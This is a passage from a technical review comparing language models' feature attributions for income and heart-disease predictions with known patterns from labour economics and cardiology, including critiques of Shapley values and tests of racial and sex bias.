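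These scores don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Suppose the full prompt gives a probability of 0.50 for a high income, deleting the marital status lowers it to 0.40, and deleting the occupation raises it to 0.60. The marital status raised the prediction and the occupation lowered it, but the similarity is 0.993 in both cases. TabSHAP's rankings can be compared with an expected order of importance, but they can't be used to calculate sign agreement. Also recording whether the probability rose or fell after each deletion would fix this.

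In its last step, TabSHAP subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to add up to one. The least important feature therefore always gets zero, even if it matters, and the total is the same whether the features moved the prediction a lot or hardly at all.

To check the rankings, Chaudhary and colleagues deleted fields from the most to the least important and tracked the probability of the model's original answer. On both the income and the heart data, this probability fell faster than when they deleted fields at random or in an order taken from a tree model. However, the check removes fields the same way TabSHAP does, so the rankings might not hold up if fields were given typical values instead of being deleted.

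A bigger limitation for studying learned priors is that Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their model, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, on labelled rows from the same datasets. Its attributions therefore mix patterns it learned before fine-tuning with patterns it learned from the labels. The method would work equally well on a zero-shot model whose token probabilities are available, but the published results don't include one.

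### Choosing the reference row

If the job in the invented example's reference row changes from sales to management and everything else stays the same, the job gets zero, because the person and the reference row now have the same job. The degree gets 1.00 instead of 0.70 and replaces the job as the more important feature. A background containing both reference rows would give the averages, 0.85 for the degree and 0.45 for the job.

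As with the heart patients' zeros, matching the reference row can hide a feature's importance. The reference person in Nan and colleagues' income data is married, so marital status should get zero for every married person, however heavily the model relies on it.

Kumar and colleagues suggest reading such attributions as explaining why the prediction differs from the one for the reference row. The reference row should therefore match the comparison in the literature. If labour economists report graduates' earnings relative to those of people who stopped at high school, the reference row should have a high-school education, not "some college".

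### Replacing a feature or leaving it out

Replacing a person's degree with "some college" measures the effect of having a degree rather than some college, while deleting the education field measures the effect of stating the person's education at all. The effect of deletion depends on what the model assumes when education is missing, and it may infer much of the person's education from the rest of the row. For example, if the prompt says that someone is a surgeon, deleting the education field removes very little information.

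Deletion also splits credit between fields that contain the same information, such as the two education columns in the income data. Suppose the invented predictor gets both columns, either one is enough to identify the degree, and a row with neither counts as "some college". The job's Shapley value rises from 0.90 to 1.00, while education's falls from 0.70 for the single degree field to 0.30 for each of the two fields, or 0.60 together. Each education field now looks much less important than the job. Kumar and colleagues use the same kind of example to show that attributions depend on which columns count as separate features. Nan and colleagues removed duplicate columns, while TabSHAP's income data still had all 14 features.

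Replacement has its own problem with related columns, because it can create people who couldn't exist. Changing only one of the two education fields produces someone with a bachelor's degree and the number for "some college". Changing only the marital status can produce a husband who has never married. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model trained on a table encountered no such rows in training, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, yet these predictions still count towards the attributions. They also cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated against people in realistic rows but behaved fairly on the artificial rows that SHAP creates, so the attributions looked harmless.

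The problem is a little different for a zero-shot language model, which never learned from the table's rows but was trained on a great deal of text about real people. It might treat "husband, never married" as a typing error and ignore one of the two facts, and the attribution would then measure how the model handles contradictions. A simple precaution is to change closely related columns together and give them one attribution.

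### Noise and rounding

Sampling only some of the orders adds noise. In the invented example, the degree contributes 0.40 in half of the orders and 1.00 in the other half, so a single random order is off from the average of 0.70 by 0.30. The standard error is 0.15 when averaging four random orders and about 0.09 when averaging ten. With more features, the contributions can vary in more ways, and randomness in the model's answers adds further noise. Nan and colleagues give standard errors for their AUCs but not for individual attributions, so it's hard to know whether a value such as −0.08 differs from zero.

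Rounding in the probabilities a model writes matters even far from 0 and 1. A step from 0.35 to 0.45 is 0.42 in log-odds. If a model writes only probabilities that end in 5, a feature that should move the prediction by 0.2 in log-odds will often appear to do nothing, and will sometimes appear to do twice as much as it should. Averaging over several backgrounds partly smooths this out, because the prediction will be close to a rounding boundary in some of them. Using token probabilities, where they are available, avoids the problem.

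Pairs may also exaggerate small differences. When two neighbouring rows differ in only one number, a model may give them different scores simply because the difference stands out. In one of Nan and colleagues' stroke cases, a glucose level of 95, against a reference of 90, got +0.51. They credit this kind of amplification for PRISM's success at telling similar wines apart. PRISM classified 61% correctly, compared with 44% for a single direct answer. Amplification helps with classification, but it could distort a measurement of how strongly a model associates glucose with strokes.

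### Objections to Shapley attributions

Some critics think the Shapley value is the wrong quantity even when it is calculated exactly. Kumar and colleagues question its additivity condition, which game theorists themselves have called a mathematical convenience. The Shapley value gives sensible results for a predictor that adds up separate effects, where a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the average. The results can be useless for a predictor that multiplies its features together, because if the features are independent and average zero, they all get the same attribution, even if one value is far larger than the others.

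This matters more for a language model whose features interact strongly. Many familiar predictors are close to additive on the log-odds scale. We can check whether a particular language model is too by changing two features separately, then together, and comparing the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. For the invented predictor, these differ by 0.60, and each feature's attribution includes half of that difference. Reporting the 0.60 separately would be more informative than including it in the two attributions.

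Another objection is that a feature's attribution doesn't show which way to change the feature to raise the score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, so the attribution of x is +2. This person might conclude that a higher x would raise their score, but any change to x would lower it.

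*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. It covers SHAP and every other method whose attributions add up to the total change and which treats features separately when they don't interact. For any attribution a feature could receive, and any way the prediction could change near the person's value for that feature, there is a possible model that has both. So without further assumptions about the model, someone who sees only the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than a random guess at whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the prediction.

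They also tested neural networks trained on five standard tables and three sets of images. For each feature, they checked whether raising it by up to a tenth of its range increased the prediction more than lowering it did. Using SHAP's attributions to answer this was close to random guessing for almost all the datasets. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the person's values sometimes did much better on the tables.

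This is a serious problem for a bank that wants to tell applicants what to change, but a less serious one for a comparison with known patterns. An expectation such as "60 hours of work a week gives a higher chance than 40" compares two stated values and doesn't depend on what happens just above 60. The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models, and all of these methods are exact when the model is linear.

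Part of the objection still stands, because a Shapley value mixes the person's own row with many artificial ones. In the invented example, removing the manager's degree lowers the log-odds by 1.00, but the attribution gives the degree only 0.70. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then querying the model directly. Getting a guaranteed answer can take many predictions. In one of their examples, finding out whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features takes roughly 20,000. But comparing 60 hours with 40 takes only two prompts per person, plus repeats to average out the noise.

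PRISM's pairs already contain much of this information. Each pair compares the person's value with the reference value against a particular background, so a study could report how many of the ten differences were positive as well as their average. An attribution of +0.1 is good evidence for a positive sign if it averages ten small increases, but not if it averages six increases and four decreases.

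Two more papers approach the problem through logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. A feature is relevant here if its value belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the classification. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the formula counting sets of features that it should exclude. These proofs show that such cases exist, not that they are common. Their definition of relevance also fits yes-or-no classifications better than probabilities, since a feature can raise a probability from 0.35 to 0.45 without ever moving it across 0.5. The proofs are still a good reason not to treat a zero as proof that the model ignores a feature. A feature also gets zero if it adds 0.5 in half of the orders and subtracts 0.5 in the other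 half.

Naudot and colleagues defend the method as a reasonable choice because its principles are clear and there is some evidence that people find it useful. *Shapley in Context* (2026) studies language models that make predictions from financial text, using Shapley values with a fixed baseline, much like a reference row. It proves that these values satisfy several conditions drawn from financial knowledge, and argues that they allow sensible comparisons between features in one model and between models for the same feature. These results support using Shapley values to compare a model with domain knowledge, but they don't answer Bilodeau and colleagues' objection about small changes. The paper also lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation.

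The last objection is about how people interpret the attributions. Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork at a company where managers judged a new model useful because its most heavily weighted features matched their business intuition. When other weights looked wrong, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math" and can pick up on things people don't know. Since the model could be defended whether or not its weights matched intuition, no set of weights could have counted against it.

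## Income predictions compared with known earnings patterns

Economists have studied earnings for decades, so we can write down the expected patterns for income, with rough sizes, before looking at any attributions. The usual starting point is an equation that Jacob Mincer published in 1974 in *Schooling, Experience, and Earnings*:

ln(earnings) = a + b × schooling + c × experience − d × experience²

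Schooling and experience are both in years. Few surveys ask about experience, so economists usually estimate it as age minus years of schooling minus six. For the annual earnings of white American men outside farming in 1959, Mincer estimated b at 0.107, c at 0.081 and d at 0.0012. Each extra year of schooling therefore went with about 11% higher earnings, and later American studies have mostly found something near 10%. Because of the squared term, earnings rise quickly at first and then flatten. With Mincer's estimates, they peak after about 34 years of work, or at age 54 for someone with 14 years of schooling.

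Managers and professionals earn more than sales workers, who earn more than farm labourers and household servants. People who run unincorporated businesses tend to earn less than employees, although a few earn a great deal. Longer hours raise annual earnings, roughly in proportion for people paid by the hour.

Married men usually earn 10% to 40% more than unmarried men with similar schooling and experience. For women, the difference is smaller and sometimes reverses. Economists disagree about how much of the men's gap exists because marriage raises earnings and how much because men with good prospects are more likely to marry, but the association alone is enough for a comparison with a model's predictions.

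The pay gap between men and women depends heavily on what we hold fixed. Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn found that American women's hourly wages in 2010 were about 21% below men's, but only about 8% below after adjusting for schooling, experience, occupation, industry and a few other factors. Black workers also earn less than white workers on average, and adjustment narrows that gap but does not close it.

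### From percentages to log-odds

These sizes are percentages of earnings, while the attributions are changes in the log-odds of earning over $50,000. To convert one into the other, suppose that the log earnings of people with identical features follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one, with scale s. The log-odds of being over the line are then

(expected log earnings − ln 50,000) / s

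and we can convert any effect on log earnings by dividing it by s. If the standard deviation among people with identical features is 0.6, a plausible figure for regressions like Mincer's, s is 0.6 × √3/π, or about 0.33. A year of schooling is then worth about 0.3 in log-odds, and a marriage premium of 10% to 40% is worth between 0.3 and 1.0. A standard deviation of 0.5 or 0.7 would change these figures by up to a fifth, so they are good enough to catch large errors but not small ones.

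### Four people from the income data

Nan and colleagues published PRISM's attributions for four people in the income data. A dash means the person has the same value as the reference row, so the attribution is zero by construction.

| Feature | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 51: +0.17 | 25: −0.41 | 47: +0.38 | 38: 0.00 |
| Type of employer | – | – | self-employed, unincorporated: −0.44 | – |
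| Education | bachelor's: +0.62 | bachelor's: +0.49 | high school: −0.45 | master's: +1.31 |
| Marital status | divorced: −0.47 | never married: −0.41 | – | – |
| Occupation | manager: +0.49 | – | farming or fishing: −0.84 | manager: +0.99 |
| Capital gain | $10,520: +1.04 | – | – | – |
| Capital loss | – | $1,876: 0.00 | – | – |
| Weekly hours | – | – | 60: +0.54 | 60: +0.53 |
| Native country | – | – | – | – |
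| Predicted probability | 0.778 | 0.283 | 0.197 | 0.902 |
| Income over $50,000? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Case 1 is a divorced manager of 51 with a bachelor's degree. The reference row starts at −0.60, a probability of 0.354. The degree adds 0.62, which brings the total to 0.02, a probability of about 0.50. The job raises the total to 0.51 and age raises it to 0.68 (probabilities of 0.62 and 0.66). Being divorced lowers it to 0.21 (0.55), so without the capital gain the model would have put this person only slightly above even odds. The capital gain raises the total to 1.25 (0.777). The published figures are 1.26 and 0.778, and the small differences come from rounding.

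All 16 nonzero attributions have the sign we would expect from labour economics. However, they cover only seven features, and the paper doesn't explain how the four people, all of whom were classified correctly, were chosen or which of its two models produced the numbers. Still, coin flips would get all seven signs right less than 1% of the time, and some of the signs require more than a general idea that good things go together. For example, being self-employed doesn't sound like a disadvantage.

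Several of the effect sizes are also plausible. "Some college" means roughly 13 or 14 years of schooling, so a bachelor's degree adds two or three years and should have an effect of about 0.6 to 0.9. PRISM's two values are 0.62 and 0.49. A master's degree should have an effect of about 1.2 to 1.5, and PRISM's value is 1.31. The two penalties for not being married, 0.47 and 0.41, correspond to an earnings premium of around 15%, within the range economists report for men.

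PRISM's attributions for age fit the known pattern less well. For someone with 14 years of schooling, Mincer's estimates imply log-odds about 2.3 lower at 25 than at 40, but only about 0.5 higher at 47 and 0.7 higher at 51. PRISM's attributions are −0.41 for age 25, +0.38 for 47 and +0.17 for 51. The signs are right, but being 25 lowers the log-odds by less than a fifth of the expected amount, and by hardly more than being 47 raises them. Mincer's data are old and cover only men, and his profile is steep partly because young people work fewer weeks in the year. Even so, PRISM's three attributions don't show the fast early rise, the best-known feature of the age profile.

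The model assigns 0.53 and 0.54 to the extra 20 hours of work. If annual earnings rose in proportion to hours, the expected figure would be 1.2. A smaller number is reasonable here because both people in the table who work 60 hours are managers or farmers, many of whom aren't paid by the hour.

As with the loan applicants, the coarse scoring limits how closely we can compare the sizes of the attributions. Nine of the 16 nonzero attributions are between 0.40 and 0.55 in size, or about one point on the ten-point scale. The larger ones, for the master's degree, the capital gain, farming and one of the two managers, are better evidence that the model distinguishes strong effects from weak ones.

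### The published summary and the table

Nan and colleagues conclude that the attributions "align with well-known socio-economic regularities". Most of the details they give are right, but a few don't match their table.

The summary lists type of employer among the features with effects near zero. Three of the four people have the same type of employer as the reference row, so their zeros don't show whether the feature matters. For the one person whose type of employer differs, the effect is −0.44, about the same as the effect of having only a high-school education. The summary also mentions native country, but all four people and the reference person come from the United States, so the table can't show whether the model uses that feature.

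Education is the largest influence in Cases 2 and 4, but the capital gain matters more in Case 1 and farming more in Case 3. The summary describes education as the largest and most consistent influence, but with so few people, the ranking mostly depends on which people were included.

The summary doesn't mention the capital loss in Case 2, which gets exactly zero. The only other zero in the table that doesn't come from matching the reference row is for being 38 instead of 40, where zero is reasonable. A capital loss can indicate higher income, because only people with investments can have one, and they tend to be better off. In the regression that Hegselmann and colleagues fitted to people's real incomes, capital losses have a positive weight of 0.26. The person in Case 2 earned less than $50,000, so ignoring the loss did no harm here, but ignoring capital losses across the dataset would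 discard useful information.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed. Nan and colleagues asked about annual income to get the starting probability of 0.354, but used "annual wage" in the prompt that produced the attributions. Wages don't include capital gains or losses, so a gain of $10,520 should be only indirect evidence of a high wage, yet its attribution is +1.04. Either the model treated investment gains as strong evidence of a high wage, or it answered the more usual question about income.

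### The older model's weights

T0's zero-shot predictions provide a wider test because Hegselmann and colleagues fitted a surrogate regression to its predictions for many people and published all 106 weights, next to those from a regression on real incomes. The surrogate's five highest weights are for capital gains, master's degrees, doctorates, bachelor's degrees and professional school. All five are among the top seven in the regression on real incomes, and the paper describes this as strong concordance.

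The two features missing from T0's top five are both about marriage. Being married to someone in the armed forces ranks first in the regression on real incomes but 27th for T0, and being married to a civilian ranks third in the regression but 16th for T0. T0 also ranks a master's degree above a doctorate, and professional school, which trains doctors and lawyers, below a bachelor's degree.

The agreement gets worse further down the list. Of the dataset's 16 education levels, T0 ranks "some college" 14th, below the first four years of primary school, and 12th grade 15th, just above preschool. Across all levels, the Spearman correlation between T0's weights and those for real incomes is 0.68. That is far from random, but a rule that counted years of schooling would do much better.

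For the 14 occupations, the correlation is about 0.54. T0 correctly puts farming, household service and manual labour near the bottom, but it puts machine operators and inspectors, whose weight in the regression on real incomes is negative, at the top. It ranks managers eighth, although they rank first by real incomes.

T0's lowest weight, −4.42, is for people who work "without pay". The corresponding weight for real incomes is only −0.17, perhaps because too few people in the data fall into this category to affect the regression much. Anyone who knows what the words mean would expect a strong negative weight, even without knowing anything about the labour market. They would also expect a negative weight for capital losses. T0's is −0.18, whereas the weight for real incomes is positive.

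Comparing single weights can be misleading, because each category has its own weight and none serves as the baseline. T0's weight is 2.28 for private employees and 0.58 for the unincorporated self-employed, so moving from private employment to self-employment lowers its prediction, as it should. The self-employment weight alone would suggest that T0 disagrees with real incomes, for which that weight is −0.34. Subtracting one category's weight from another's also allows the regressions to be compared with PRISM, whose attributions are differences from a reference row.

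| Change | Real incomes | T0 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some college to high school | −0.36 | +2.04 | −0.45 |
| Some college to bachelor's | +0.77 | +4.95 | +0.62, +0.49 |
| Some college to master's | +1.09 | +6.57 | +1.31 |
| Sales to management | +0.48 | −0.35 | +0.49, +0.99 |
| Sales to farming or fishing | −1.28 | −4.71 | −0.84 |
| Private employee to self-employed | −0.45 | −1.69 | −0.44 |
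| Married to divorced | −2.21 | −2.33 | −0.47 |
| Married to never married | −2.66 | −1.78 | −0.41 |

PRISM's values have the same sign as those from the regression on real incomes in all eight rows, and T0's do in six. Except in the last two rows, PRISM's values are also fairly close in size to those for real incomes. The nearly exact match on self-employment is partly luck, given the one-point steps. PRISM used newer models, a different prompt and a different attribution method, so the table can't show which of these made the difference. The newer models probably account for some of it, because a change of method is unlikely to make managers appear to earn less than sales staff.

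The dataset and the economics literature disagree about marriage. The regression on the dataset gives a difference of 2.2 in log-odds, more than twice the top of the range we got from economists' estimates. The regression has only one weight for age, so it can't fit the steep rise in earnings through people's twenties, and marital status may pick up some of that rise because young people are less likely to be married. Marital status also overlaps with the dataset's separate column for relationship to the head of the household, which makes it hard to predict how the regression will split the effect between them. PRISM's penalties of 0.41 and 0.47 are reasonable by the standard of the literature, but a comparison with the dataset alone would count them as too small, even though they may be sounder than the regression's estimate.

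The weights for age, hours and capital gains are hard to compare with PRISM's attributions until we know the weights' units. An age weight of 0.41 per year would make a 60-year-old's odds thousands of times a 40-year-old's, so the weights must be for larger steps, almost certainly standard deviations. A standard deviation of weekly hours is about 12, so the regression on real incomes gives about 0.7 for 20 extra hours, not far from PRISM's 0.53 and 0.54. For the 15 years between ages 25 and 40, it gives about 0.45, close to PRISM's 0.41, though the regression averages the steep and flat parts of the age profile. For the capital gain of $10,520, it gives about 3.4, more than three times PRISM's figure.

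### Rankings from a tree model

Chaudhary and colleagues compared their fine-tuned language model with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, by ranking the income features by their importance to each model. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was about 0.65. Unrelated rankings of 14 features would have a correlation beyond ±0.54 only about 5% of the time, so the two rankings are almost certainly related. Capital gains and marital status were important to both models.

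The language model gave more weight to occupation and education, while the tree model gave more to precise numbers such as weekly hours. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a semantic bias and suggest that language models rely on features whose values carry meaning as words. This is plausible because "Exec-managerial" can evoke a lot of text about managers' pay, while "45" means little without its column name. But the researchers describe the pattern only qualitatively, and it doesn't appear in T0's weights, where weekly hours rank 21st of 106, compared with 20th for real incomes.

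The correlation describes the model after fine-tuning and doesn't cover signs. The two rankings also came from different attribution methods, which could explain part of the disagreement. In *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) applied six methods of estimating Shapley values to a single neural network trained on the income data. Three methods ranked age and capital gains first. Another ranked marital status and relationship first, one added relationship and sex to the important features, and one ranked capital gains first and everything else about equal. Since methods can disagree this much about one network, the correlation of 0.65 between two models, each measured with a different method, may understate how alike the models are.

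Lu and colleagues also used domain knowledge to judge which method had done best. They preferred the rankings led by age and capital gains, partly because they thought sex, marital status and relationship "tend not to be so related to income". Labour economics and the dataset both contradict this. Being married has one of the highest weights in the regression on real incomes. Domain knowledge therefore counts against their choice, if anything, but the choice may still be right because their preferred method also did best on a separate numerical test.

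### Sex and race

Unlike PRISM's income prompt, T0's included sex, race and relationship to the head of the household. For unmarried people, the effect of sex is the difference between the weights for men and women, which is 2.66 for T0 and 0.71 in the regression on real incomes. For married people, we also have to add the weights for "husband" and "wife". The total is then 1.64 higher for husbands for T0, but 0.46 higher for wives in the regression on real incomes.

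That reversal would surprise most labour economists, who usually find a wider gap between married men and women than between single ones. It probably reflects how this table records couples or which wives it includes. The direction of T0's gap matches the literature but not the table, which is weak evidence that T0 wasn't just repeating patterns from the table. Its size fits the literature less well, because T0's gap is smaller for married people than for single ones.

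A gap of 2.66 is large, but almost all of T0's weights are larger than those for real incomes. Its weight for hours is about three times as large, and its gaps between farming and sales and between unmarried men and women are both nearly four times as large. T0 therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate sex more than other features. The case for exaggeration is stronger for race, since the difference between white and Black people is 1.73 for T0 and 0.29 for real incomes, about six times as large, and the difference between white people and American Indians is about eight times as large. But some education gaps are inflated just as much, so even this exaggeration isn't clearly specific to race.

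There is little evidence from newer models, even though the income data are a standard test in fairness research. Many of these studies try to make predictions fairer, and they start by keeping the model from using sex or race. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) removed both from the prompts. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) told the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible and added some general socioeconomic expectations to the prompt. Predictions made with that prompt depend on how well the model follows the instruction and on the expectations it was given, so they are poor evidence of the model's own prior.

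A model that guesses at random will treat all groups alike, so finding no gap doesn't always mean that a model has no bias. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested VaultGemma-1B, a small model whose training method limits how much it can retain about any one training example, alongside ordinary models. Without labelled examples in the prompt, all of them predicted income at chance level and showed almost no gap between racial groups. When the researchers added examples, accuracy rose substantially and racial gaps appeared in every model. The gaps varied more with how the researchers chose the examples than with the model, which suggests that they came largely from the examples.

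*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tested a zero-shot language model that predicted income with an accuracy of 0.768. The share of people it labelled as high earners was 26.2 percentage points higher for men than for women, compared with 18.1 points for the study's default classifier. In the dataset, about 30% of men and 11% of women have incomes over $50,000, a gap of roughly 19 points. The language model's predictions seem at first to overstate this gap.

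The language model also labelled too many people of both sexes as high earners. Its accuracy and recall imply that it gave this label to about 36% of people, against 24% in the data, assuming the reported recall is an average over the two classes. Labelling more people as high earners can widen the gap between men and women in percentage points even if the effect of sex on the log-odds stays the same. In log-odds, the gap is about 1.3 for the language model, 1.3 for real incomes and 1.4 for the default classifier, so the language model's overall gap is about right by this measure.

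Among people with high incomes, the language model correctly identified men more often than women by 17.9 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the classifier. Some of the difference between the models may again depend on each one's threshold for predicting a high income. These figures also don't isolate the effect of sex. The men and women in the dataset differ in their hours and occupations, so even a model that didn't use sex could produce a large gap.

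In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) ran a better test of whether models exaggerate differences by race. They built prompts from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large census survey, using ten features including race. They told the models that the respondents lived in the United States in 2018 and asked whether each person's income was above $50,000. About 37% of the people in the sample had incomes above that amount. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, on 160,000 people.

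Most of the models ranked people well. Every model with at least 8 billion parameters beat a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people, which had an AUC of 0.79. The best model reached 0.86, below XGBoost's 0.90. The models' probabilities were much less reliable. When the models chose between two answers, those with only basic training gave probabilities too close to 0.5, while those further trained to follow instructions gave probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Asking the instruction-trained models for a numerical probability instead usually improved their results, and GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

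To study race, Cruz and colleagues compared people with the same true chance of a high income. A model that matches the real differences between groups should give these people the same average score, whatever their race. The model exaggerates the gap if it gives Black people lower scores and suppresses it if it gives them higher ones. This is a stricter test than comparing average predictions, which would differ between groups even for a perfect model.

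The instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B did worst. Among people with the same true probability of a high income, they scored Black people lower than Asian people by an average of 0.17 and 0.13, respectively. Near the middle of the scale, a difference of 0.17 is about 0.7 in log-odds, as much as the effect of two extra years of schooling. Both models also scored Black people lower than white people with the same true probability. None of the other 15 models showed such a striking gap, and some of the models without instruction training overestimated Black people's chances relative to other groups.

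By this measure, some language models exaggerate racial differences in income, some understate them, and many come reasonably close. Models that rank people about equally well can err in opposite directions, so a good AUC doesn't indicate which way a model errs. All these models are now old, and companies have put a lot of effort into changing how their models respond to questions about race, so a result for one model in 2024 is a weak basis for predicting what a current one would do.

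### Patterns recovered, missed and untested

The table below counts a pattern as recovered if the sign is right, and notes large errors in size or order.

| Pattern | PRISM's four cases | T0's weights |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling, higher income | Recovered, with plausible sizes | Recovered for degrees, but "some college" is far too low |
| Income rises with age | Recovered | Recovered |
| The rise is steepest for the young | Missed, on three people | Untested, because age has one weight |
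| Managers above sales workers | Recovered | Missed |
| Farm workers below sales workers | Recovered | Recovered |
| Self-employed (unincorporated) below private employees | Recovered | Recovered |
| Longer hours, higher income | Recovered | Recovered |
| Married people above unmarried people | Recovered; weaker than in the data, but in line with the literature | Recovered |
| Capital gains go with high income | Recovered | Recovered |
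| Capital losses go with high income (in the data) | Missed; attribution of zero | Missed; wrong sign |
| Men above women | Untested | Recovered, including for married people, where the data reverse |
| White people above Black people | Untested | Recovered, but about six times the gap in the data |

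## Heart-disease predictions compared with clinical knowledge

Doctors use risk equations to estimate how likely members of the public are to have a heart attack or similar event in the next ten years, and diagnostic tables to estimate how likely a patient with symptoms is to have narrowed arteries already. The heart data are closer to the diagnostic tables, but they cover only patients whom doctors had chosen for an angiogram. This selection seems to reverse one of the best-known patterns in cardiology.

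### The clinical patterns

Coronary heart disease usually develops over decades, as fatty deposits narrow the arteries that supply the heart. It becomes more common with age, and men tend to develop it about ten years earlier than women. High blood pressure damages the artery walls, and cholesterol is a main ingredient of the deposits. Diabetes, which causes high fasting blood sugar, speeds up the process.

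For rough sizes, we can use an equation that Ralph D'Agostino and colleagues published in 2008. It comes from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed people from a Massachusetts town since 1948. For men who don't take blood-pressure drugs, age, blood pressure and cholesterol contribute

3.06 × ln(age) + 1.93 × ln(systolic blood pressure) + 1.12 × ln(total cholesterol)

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading. Adding 1 to the sum of the risk-factor terms multiplies the rate of first heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events by about 2.72, so for uncommon events the sum works much like log-odds. A cholesterol level of 240 instead of 200 adds 1.12 × ln(240/200), or 0.20, and diabetes adds 0.57.

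Chest pain is a symptom, not a cause, and its type matters a great deal. Typical angina is a discomfort behind the breastbone that exertion brings on and rest relieves. Atypical angina has two of these three features, and non-anginal pain has at most one. In 1979 George Diamond and James Forrester estimated how many people in each group have narrowed coronary arteries:

| | Typical angina | Atypical angina | Non-anginal pain | No symptoms |
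|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 50–59 | 92% | 59% | 22% | 10% |
| Women aged 50–59 | 79% | 32% | 8% | 3% |
| Women aged 30–39 | 26% | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |

Newer guidelines use much lower figures, but the order is the same. The European Society of Cardiology's 2019 guidelines give a man in his fifties a 32% chance with typical angina, 17% with atypical angina and 11% with non-anginal pain.

The other features come from the electrocardiogram and an exercise test. Exercise makes the heart need more blood, which narrowed arteries can't deliver. Patients with the disease are therefore more likely to get angina during the test, and they often have to stop at a lower heart rate. Their ST segment also tends to drop, and doctors usually treat a drop of at least 1 mm as abnormal. When Gianrossi and colleagues pooled 147 studies in 1989, about 68% of patients with narrowed arteries had an abnormal result,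 against 23% of those without. An upsloping ST segment is the least worrying, a flat one is worse, and a downsloping one is usually the worst.

### Four patients from the heart data

Nan and colleagues published PRISM's attributions for four heart patients. Each patient's value is in brackets. A dash again means that the value matches the reference row, which describes a 53-year-old man with a flat ST segment, no exercise-induced angina and "asymptomatic" as his type of chest pain.

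| Feature | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.00 (52) | 0.00 (58) | −0.73 (34) | −0.12 (48) |
| Sex | – | – | −0.53 (female) | – |
| Type of chest pain | – | +0.70 (non-anginal) | +0.42 (atypical angina) | – |
| Resting blood pressure | +0.43 (170) | +0.38 (150) | −0.49 (118) | 0.00 (132) |
| Cholesterol | +0.45 (223) | +0.29 (219) | 0.00 (210) | +0.37 (272) |
| Fasting blood sugar | – | – | – | – |
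| Resting electrocardiogram | – | +0.33 (abnormal) | – | +0.45 (abnormal) |
| Maximum heart rate | +0.19 (126) | 0.00 (118) | −0.45 (192) | 0.00 (139) |
| Exercise-induced angina | +0.89 (yes) | +0.87 (yes) | – | – |
| ST depression | +0.44 (1.5) | −0.59 (0.0) | 0.00 (0.7) | −0.44 (0.2) |
| ST slope | – | – | −0.48 (upsloping) | −0.44 (upsloping) |
| Predicted probability | 0.885 | 0.835 | 0.068 | 0.367 |
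| Heart disease? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The prediction for the woman in Case 3 starts from the reference row's −0.36, a probability of 0.41. Being 34 lowers the total to −1.09 (0.25), and being female lowers it to −1.62 (0.16). Her blood pressure, ST slope and heart rate lower it to −3.04 (0.05), and her atypical angina then raises it to −2.62 (0.068). Diamond and Forrester's figure for a woman in her thirties with atypical angina is 4%, so the model's estimate is sensible.

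All 22 nonzero attributions have the sign expected from cardiology, and they cover every feature except fasting blood sugar. Random guessing would get ten out of ten signs right only about once in 1,000 tries. But a simple rule that treated every high or abnormal result as evidence of heart disease would also get most of these signs right.

Two features are harder to judge. Reaching a high heart rate during exercise is a good sign, although a high heart rate sounds dangerous, and the model correctly gives it −0.45 in Case 3. The model is also right twice about whether an upsloping ST segment is better or worse than a flat one, which most people wouldn't know. These results are the best evidence in the table that the model uses medical information and not just the tone of the words.

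Nan and colleagues conclude that "the factor impacts align with real-world clinical patterns", but their discussion contains some mistakes. They describe non-flat ST slopes as protective, but these include downsloping segments, which are usually a bad sign. They also say the effect of ST depression is positive or near zero in every case except the second, but it is −0.44 in Case 4. The printed total for Case 4 is −0.63 instead of −0.18 because it leaves out the +0.45 for the abnormal electrocardiogram. The predicted probability of 0.367 includes that value, so the error doesn't affect the prediction.

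### How well the sizes fit

The Framingham equation predicts future events in the general population, so it is only a rough guide to the size of these attributions. The table uses the women's equation for Case 3 and the men's equation for the other cases.

| Change from the reference row | Framingham | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Age 53 to 34 (Case 3) | −1.03 | −0.73 |
| Age 53 to 48 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
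| Age 53 to 58 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Blood pressure 133 to 170 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Blood pressure 133 to 150 | +0.23 | +0.38 |
| Blood pressure 133 to 118 (Case 3) | −0.33 | −0.49 |
| Cholesterol 212 to 219 | +0.04 | +0.29 |
| Cholesterol 212 to 223 | +0.06 | +0.45 |
| Cholesterol 212 to 272 | +0.28 | +0.37 |

The blood pressure figures are fairly close to those expected from clinical knowledge. The age figures are too small, as they were for income. Cholesterol fits worst, because the two small rises have about eight times the expected effect. One person's cholesterol can easily vary by 11 points from week to week, so a cardiologist would hardly distinguish 223 from 212.

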